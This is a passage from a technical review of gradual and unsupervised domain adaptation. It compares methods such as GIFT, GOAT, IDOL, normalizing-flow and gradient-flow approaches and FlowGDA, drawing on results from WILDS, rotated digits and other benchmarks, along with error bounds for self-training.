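| FixMatch | 71.0 ± 4.9 | 32.1 ± 2.0 | 31.0 ± 1.3 |
| Noisy Student | 86.7 ± 1.7 | 37.8 ± 0.6 | 32.1 ± 0.7 |
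| SwAV | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 36.3 ± 1.0 | 29.0 ± 2.0 |

Unlabelled data clearly helped only on Camelyon17 and FMoW, and only with Noisy Student and SwAV. These are the two WILDS datasets that Abnar and colleagues used, so their results might overstate what self-training can do on natural shifts in general. No method beat ordinary training on iWildCam, where the unlabelled images came from cameras outside the target, or on predicting wealth from satellite images, finding wheat heads in photographs or predicting the properties of molecules. On the two text datasets, the methods did about as well as ordinary training.

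Sagawa and colleagues also ran the methods on DomainNet, a standard benchmark, going from photographs to sketches. All the methods except CORAL beat training on source labels alone, so their versions weren't weak. FixMatch did very well on the sketches and badly on the hospital data, so success on one kind of shift is a poor guide to success on another.

Much of the improvement on Camelyon17 came from augmentation (distorting the training images), which raised accuracy by 11.2 points without any unlabelled data. Noisy Student added another 4.7 points. One distortion changes the colours at random, which imitates differences in stain between hospitals. This gives the model some of the variety that intermediate data would provide, without requiring any knowledge of the target hospital.

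On Camelyon17, standard training with augmentation had a standard deviation of 7.4 points across seeds, which is more than the gain from Noisy Student. The 2021 preprint gives only one figure per method, which isn't enough for a fine comparison on this dataset. Noisy Student also cut the standard deviation to 1.7 points, and for a hospital this consistency might matter as much as the higher average.

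Sagawa and colleagues suggest that FixMatch did worse than Noisy Student because it changes its pseudo-labels constantly from the start of training, before the model is accurate. This need not conflict with the finding that more teacher updates help GIFT, because GIFT starts from a trained teacher and each update comes with mixtures slightly nearer the target. FixMatch faces the full shift from the first batch, so frequent relabelling may only repeat its early mistakes.

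There is also much room for improvement. On FMoW, a model given the true labels of the "unlabelled" images scored 58.7%, 23.9 points more than one trained on the source labels alone. Noisy Student, which used the same images without their labels, gained 3.0 points.

The numbers in the preprint and in WILDS 2.0 are not directly comparable, because Abnar and colleagues did not score FMoW by its worst region and used a different Camelyon17 split. The choice of hospital alone can change the result greatly. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a network trained on three of the hospitals scored 96.6% on new images from those three, but 78.7% and 67.3% on images from the other two.

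### Evaluations with stronger models

Pre-trained networks have improved greatly since 2021. In *UDA-Bench*, Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker (2024) compared adaptation methods under standardized conditions and found that the methods help less with more advanced networks. They also found that current methods make too little use of unlabelled data, much as the FMoW result suggests.

In *Who Needs Labels?*, Gardès, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested DANN and CORAL on top of DINOv3, a large image network that Meta pre-trained without labels. Both methods had access to unlabelled target images. The comparison below uses the WILDS versions of FMoW and iWildCam, scored by worst-group accuracy and macro F1 on the shifted data.

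| Method | Unlabelled target images? | FMoW | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 frozen, small classifier on top | No | 45.0 | 51.4 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | No | 40.5 | 43.4 |
| Group DRO | No | 46.4 | 26.1 |
| CORAL | Yes | 45.9 | 38.5 |
| DANN | Yes | 46.2 | 38.5 |
| FINO | No | 53.3 | 52.9 |

On FMoW, DANN, which uses unlabelled target images, beat ordinary fine-tuning by 5.7 points, but most of that gain only recovered performance that fine-tuning had lost relative to the frozen network. Group DRO, which gives more weight to the groups of source images with the highest loss, did just as well without any target images. On iWildCam, DANN and CORAL were both almost 13 points below the frozen network.

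Gardès and colleagues propose FINO, a method that continues the label-free training on source images and uses the information recorded with them, such as place and date. For FMoW, they trained the network to keep information about the region and discard information about the year. A date can therefore be useful even without a sequence of intermediate data to put in order. But someone has to decide which information to keep, because the gain disappeared when they encouraged the network to keep all 13 recorded factors on FMoW.

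In their tests, results also depended heavily on settings. On microscope images of proteins, DANN scored 50.2 with one weight on its domain classifier and 30.5 with another. A user with no target labels could easily pick the worse weight.

Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, measured how much performance is lost when a model must be chosen without target labels. They trained ten adaptation methods on brain scans and chest X-rays from different sources, with three settings each, and saved 150 versions of the model per method. Over seven transfers, the best version averaged 90.8% on the target, but finding it required the target labels. The best existing selection rule that doesn't use those labels reached 81.5%. Their own rule, which picks the version that agrees most with a combined vote of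 promising candidates, reached 84.5%, still 6.4 points below the best version.

Pseudo-labels can also help choose among candidate models. In *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs*, Weill and Wang (2026) train the candidates on half of the source data and a separate labelling model on the other half, then keep the candidate that best fits the labelling model's predictions on the target. They prove guarantees for this procedure only when the relation between inputs and labels is the same in both domains, which is not true of the rotated crescents.

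Some recent work adapts the model while it is in use, without going back to the source data. Turnbull, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation For Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts*, found gains of up to 11.34%. Methods that make the model's predictions more confident worked best on clean target data, while adjusting the typical example that represents each class worked better when the target was further from the source. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) covers Camelyon17 and ImageNet-R, two of the datasets in the 2021 preprint. Its method removes features that seem to have no causal connection with the label. On ImageNet-R, it did 1.7% better than earlier methods that don't retrain the network.

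None of these evaluations tests gradual adaptation on the WILDS datasets, and research on gradual methods still relies largely on other data. *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* reports results on rotated digits, recoloured digits, the yearbook portraits and a table of forest-cover data. Its method beat the strongest earlier gradual method by 6.4 points on the rotated digits and 7.4 on the recoloured ones, both artificial shifts. The gain was 2.8 points on the portraits, where the shift occurred naturally in photographs taken over decades.

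## Which intermediate distributions help: later theory and tests

GIFT assumes that a linear mixture of a source and a target representation is a good substitute for a real example from between the two domains. Abnar and colleagues did not prove this assumption. There are many ways to turn one distribution into another, and several groups have since studied which ones suit self-training.

### A bound that adds instead of multiplying

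Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a new limit on the error of gradual self-training. As before, $\alpha_0$ is the source model's error, $T$ the number of steps and $n$ the number of unlabelled examples per step. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, the older bound of Kumar and colleagues and the newer one are

$$e^{O(T)}\left(\alpha_0+\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{n}}\right)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \alpha_0+T\Delta+\frac{T}{\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}}.$$

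$\Delta$ is the average Wasserstein distance between neighbouring distributions, roughly how far a typical point has to move from one step to the next. The term $T/\sqrt n$ is the error from fitting a limited number of pseudo-labels at every step, and the last term shrinks as the total amount of data grows. The newer bound adds error at each step, whereas the older bound multiplies it.

He and Wang set out the proof in more detail. They assume limits on how fast a classifier's output changes with its input and how fast the loss changes with the output. The average loss of any fixed classifier can then rise at most in proportion to the average distance the data move. A student that fits its teacher's outputs ends up with nearly the same loss as the teacher, so the increases add up from step to step. The newer analysis can also use an average distance, which is less sensitive to outliers than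 the maximum distance used in the older one.

The product $T\Delta$ is the total length of the path from source to target. It can't be less than the direct Wasserstein distance between them, and it equals that distance only if the intermediate distributions lie in order along the Wasserstein geodesic, the shortest path. He and Wang recommend spacing them evenly along it. Even spacing doesn't change the total length, but it minimizes the largest step for a given number of steps, which also helps meet Kumar and colleagues' margin condition. The theory is less helpful for choosing the number of steps, because the best number depends on how large a step the user allows. He and Wang suggest trying several numbers and checking each on target examples with very confident pseudo-labels.

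The bound can rank paths, but it doesn't show that gradual self-training beats using the source model without adaptation. Applying the same argument once, directly from source to target, limits the unadapted model's error to $\alpha_0$ plus a constant times the direct distance, and no path is shorter than that distance. The case for taking small steps therefore still depends on the margin argument and on experiments.

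The theorem also relies on a distance that an algorithm cannot measure, because it compares inputs and labels together and the target has no labels. He and Wang address this by assuming a feature space in which the same representation has the same label probabilities in every domain. Under that assumption, one classifier could serve both source and target, which is not true of the rotated crescents in their raw coordinates.

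### GIFT's formula and the shortest path

To construct a Wasserstein geodesic, one pairs the source and target points at the least total cost and then moves each source point in a straight line to its partner at constant speed. After a fraction $\lambda$ of the journey, a point that started at $x$ and is heading for $y$ has reached

$$(1-\lambda)x+\lambda y.$$

This is GIFT's formula for a virtual sample. With least-cost pairing, GIFT's mixtures therefore approximate the shortest path between the two sets of representations, and equal increases in $\lambda$ give equal steps along it. Other pairings use the same formula but can give a longer path. In the earlier one-dimensional example, where both classes move 1.5 to the right, the path length is 1.5 with the correct pairs and 2.5 with the wrong pairs.

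The match is only approximate. GIFT pairs examples within a small batch, so a source example's best partner in the whole target set is usually missing from the batch. The pairing also depends on predicted labels. In addition, the representations change as the student trains, which moves the ends of the path.

### GOAT

He and Wang turned the theory into a method called GOAT (Generative Gradual Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport). It passes all the source and target images through the first two convolutional layers of the source model, uses optimal transport to pair examples across the two full datasets, and generates mixtures at even intervals along the line between each pair. A source example can split its weight among several partners. GOAT then trains the rest of the network on these generated domains by ordinary gradual self-training. If some real intermediate data exist, GOAT fills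 the gaps between neighbouring real domains in the same way.

Exactly pairing $n$ source examples with $n$ target examples takes time on the order of $n^3\log n$. For large datasets, He and Wang use an approximation that takes nearly $n^2$ time, and they drop pairs with very small weights to save memory.

They tested GOAT on four datasets. In the rotated digits, the target images are the source images turned by 45 degrees. In the colour-shifted digits, every pixel value goes up by 1. The other two are the yearbook portraits and the tabular forest-cover data. The table below compares self-training on the available data alone with GOAT when it adds four generated domains between each pair of neighbouring domains. Figures are target accuracy in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals over five runs.

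| Dataset | No real intermediate domains | The same, with GOAT | Four real intermediate domains | The same, with GOAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 50.3 ± 0.7 | 47.5 ± 2.8 | 75.5 ± 2.0 | 82.7 ± 1.8 |
| Colour-shifted digits | 40.5 ± 5.5 | 79.1 ± 3.0 | 77.4 ± 7.2 | 91.3 ± 1.2 |
| Portraits | 73.3 ± 1.3 | 74.2 ± 2.5 | 82.0 ± 1.4 | 81.8 ± 1.6 |
| Forest cover | 63.0 ± 2.3 | 66.5 ± 2.0 | 67.7 ± 1.7 | 69.4 ± 2.0 |

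On the colour-shifted digits, generated domains alone did about as well as four real ones. On the rotated digits, generated domains alone gave no benefit, while four real domains added 25 points. This is probably because the colour shift follows a straight line and rotation follows a curve. The midpoint between an image and its colour-shifted copy is the same image with half the shift, but the midpoint between an upright digit and its rotated copy is two faint digits on top of each other. Mixing internal representations reduces this problem but apparently doesn't remove it. Real intermediate domains divide the curve into shorter pieces, each closer to a straight line, and with them GOAT helped on the rotated digits too.

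CoVi, an adaptation method that builds on mixup, also scored slightly below plain self-training on the rotated digits when it had no real intermediate data (48.4%). It scored only 40.0% on the colour-shifted digits, where GOAT did well.

He and Wang ran two further tests on the rotated digits that bear on GIFT's design, both with two real intermediate domains. The first varied how images were paired. Random and uniform pairings gave no real improvement over plain gradual self-training, whereas least-cost pairing did almost as well as pairing each image with its own rotated copy. This supports Abnar and colleagues' finding that random pairing works worse. However, every source image here has an exact partner in the target, which would hardly ever happen with slides from two hospitals. The second test varied the layer at which images were mixed. Mixing at the raw input worked much worse than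 mixing at the second convolutional layer, and later layers were worse again. GIFT mixes at the input and at two early layers, so it may do better without mixing at the input.

### Ordering real data instead

If intermediate images exist but nobody has recorded their order, there may be no need to generate any. Chen and Chao's Intermediate Domain Labeler (IDOL) sorts such images into a rough sequence with domain classifiers, then refines the sequence so that each domain preserves enough of the information needed to classify the one before it. On standard gradual adaptation data, self-training along IDOL's sequence worked about as well as along the predefined one, and sometimes better.

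IDOL replaces the annotation in Abnar and colleagues' condition (b), while GIFT and GOAT replace the missing data in condition (a). A hospital with a mixed archive from many scanners would probably do better to try IDOL first, because real intermediate domains helped much more than generated ones on the rotated digits.

### Paths that can curve

*Gradual Domain Adaptation via Normalizing Flows* (Sagawa and Hino, 2022) replaces both straight lines and self-training with a normalizing flow, a reversible network that turns one distribution into another. (This is Shogo Sagawa, not the Sagawa who worked on WILDS 2.0.) The flow learns a velocity for every position and time, so its paths can bend. It carries a target example back through the intermediate domains to the source, then to a set of Gaussian clusters, one for each class. The cluster where the example ends up determines its label.

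They compared their flow with optimal transport, the basis of GOAT, on two crescents rotated by up to 90 degrees. The flow produced plausible crescents at the angles in between, and optimal transport did not. They compared plots, without accuracy scores. The comparison did not include GIFT, but the result is relevant because least-cost pairing would give GIFT the same kind of path as optimal transport.

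A curved path still needs data to guide it. On a toy dataset called Block, in which five classes each move sideways, the flow reached a target accuracy of 0.999 when it trained on two real intermediate domains. Without them it reached 0.181, slightly below the 0.2 expected from guessing. Both results are for Sagawa and Hino's flow, not GIFT.

The position of the intermediate data matters too. With upright digits as the source, digits rotated by 60 degrees as the target and one intermediate domain, the flow did best when that domain was at 30 degrees. At about 9 or 51 degrees, accuracy was lower on average and varied more from run to run. This fits the advice to space steps evenly. Having an intermediate domain mattered more than where it was placed, and even the worst-placed one was better than none.

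Sagawa and Hino also ran GIFT as a baseline, repeating each test ten times. They used image, clothing and cell datasets and three versions of a dataset on the toxicity of chemicals. One version of GIFT used only source and target data, and another, Sequential GIFT, also went through the real intermediate domain. Their flow matched or beat all the baselines on every dataset, and its advantage was clearest on the rotated digits, where the shift was largest.

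This is the most direct later test of GIFT, but it has two weaknesses. The flow used real intermediate data that basic GIFT lacked, so only Sequential GIFT is a fair comparison. Sagawa and Hino also compressed every dataset to a few dimensions before training and gave the baselines a small, fully connected network. Abnar and colleagues designed GIFT to mix the early layers of a large image network, and compression could remove much of the structure that makes this useful.

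### Ambiguous labels

Zhuang, Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Gradient Flow*, raise a different objection, that the samples generated by GIFT, GOAT and the normalizing flow can have ambiguous labels. A mixture of a 3 and an 8, for example, may be neither digit. Even the line between two samples of the same class can pass through a region that belongs to another class, as it easily could if the classes were interlocking crescents. GIFT's confidence filter removes some of these samples, but removing many of them leaves gaps in the path. Zhuang and colleagues add that repeated rounds of pseudo-labelling can make training unstable.

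Their method starts from labelled source examples and moves them toward the target in many small steps, keeping the original labels. Each step from $x_k$ to $x_{k+1}$ has the form

$$x_{k+1}=x_k+\eta_1 s(x_k)+\sqrt{2\eta_1}\,\xi-\eta_2\nabla L(x_k,y)+\eta_3 v(x_k).$$

The function $s$ points toward regions where target data are dense, and $\xi$ is random noise. The term with $\nabla L$ pushes the example back toward positions where the current classifier confidently predicts its original label $y$. The last term, $v$, steadies the motion. A network learns $v$ from straight lines between source and target examples, so straight lines still influence the path, along with the other terms. The three step sizes $\eta_1,\eta_2,\eta_3$ control the balance among these terms. After each batch of steps, the classifier trains on the moved examples with their original labels, so it needs no pseudo-labels.

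Zhuang and colleagues compared this gradient-flow method with others, but not with GIFT, on the portraits and on digits rotated by 45 and 60 degrees. Only the third row of the table uses real intermediate data, from about four domains.

| Method | Portraits | Digits, 45° | Digits, 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model, no adaptation | 76.5 | 57.1 | 37.5 |
| Self-training on the target | 77.0 | 60.2 | 39.8 |
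| Gradual self-training, four real domains | 81.5 | 66.5 | 56.9 |
| GOAT | 83.2 | 61.5 | 46.3 |
| Normalizing flow | 84.6 | 62.6 | 42.2 |
| Gradient flow | 86.2 | 67.7 | 54.2 |

At 60 degrees, four real domains still beat every generated path, though the gradient flow came within 3 points. It beat the real domains on the two smaller shifts. When Zhuang and colleagues kept only the movement toward dense target regions, accuracy at 60 degrees fell from 54.2% to 47.0%. They credit the label-preserving term in particular, which supports their objection. On Office-Home, which contains images of everyday objects in four visual styles, adding the gradient flow raised CoVi's average accuracy only from 73.1% to 73.6%.

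The label-preserving term needs careful tuning. On the portraits, increasing its step size by 50% reduced accuracy from 86.4% to 74.5%. Keeping the original label helps only if the example moves to the right class, so this method can learn swapped classes, as GIFT can.

Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation*, address another weakness of the gradient flow, which is that it has to estimate how dense the target data are at each point. A poor estimate can move examples to places with hardly any target data. Their method instead learns directly from samples how to move the examples. Each step balances how far the examples move against how much they still differ from the target.

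They also prove that the simplest version of this problem can have several equally good solutions, for example when a cluster is equally far from two target clusters. The earlier 90-degree rotation example has the same tie. Adding a regularization term gives the problem a single solution, but the formula doesn't include class labels, so this solution may not send each class to the right place. Chen and colleagues say they do not try to show that gradual adaptation is better than direct adaptation.

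### Back to real intermediate data

Several recent methods assume that ordered intermediate data exist and are designed to make better use of them. *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* assumes a smooth sequence of domains with small differences between neighbours. Neither this method nor Heidarizadeh and colleagues' confidence-guided method includes a procedure for when the sequence is missing.

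FlowGDA, the method in *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, uses the same straight-line formula as GIFT. It mixes a representation $z_l$ from one domain with a representation $z_r$ from the next to get $(1-t)z_l+tz_r$. GIFT would train the classifier on this mixture, but FlowGDA trains a second network to predict the velocity at that point, $z_r-z_l$. Where lines between different pairs cross, the network learns an average of their directions, so the resulting path can curve even though each line is straight.

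A second velocity network moves labelled source examples toward the current domain, and the original source classifier must still classify the moved examples correctly. Removing this requirement lowered accuracy by an average of 2.3 percentage points over four datasets, more than any other change tested. Like the gradient flow's results, this suggests that preserving each example's class along the path matters, as well as the path's shape.

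FlowGDA needs real domains in a meaningful order, so it can't replace GIFT when there are no intermediate data. Its error bound also includes the lowest combined error that any single classifier can achieve on source and target, so the bound guarantees little for the rotated crescents.

### Scores from different set-ups

Accuracy figures are not comparable across these papers. GOAT's score on digits rotated by 45 degrees is 47.5% in He and Wang's test with four generated domains and no real ones, 61.5% in Zhuang and colleagues' test without real domains, and up to 86.4% in He and Wang's test with four real domains. The results for the portraits also conflict. In He and Wang's tests, four real domains gave clearly higher accuracy than generated ones, while in Zhuang and colleagues' tests GOAT's generated domains gave higher accuracy. Zhuang and colleagues compressed the images first, as Sagawa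 and Hino did, which may account for the difference.

FlowGDA's comparison table seems to mix results obtained with and without real intermediate domains. For rotated digits, it lists 86.4% for GOAT, which matches He and Wang's run with four real domains, and 62.6% for the normalizing flow, which matches Zhuang and colleagues' run with none. When Zhuang and colleagues tested the two methods under the same conditions, the normalizing flow did slightly better. FlowGDA's own 97.0% comes from training along a chain of real domains, so its lead over methods that had none partly reflects the extra data.
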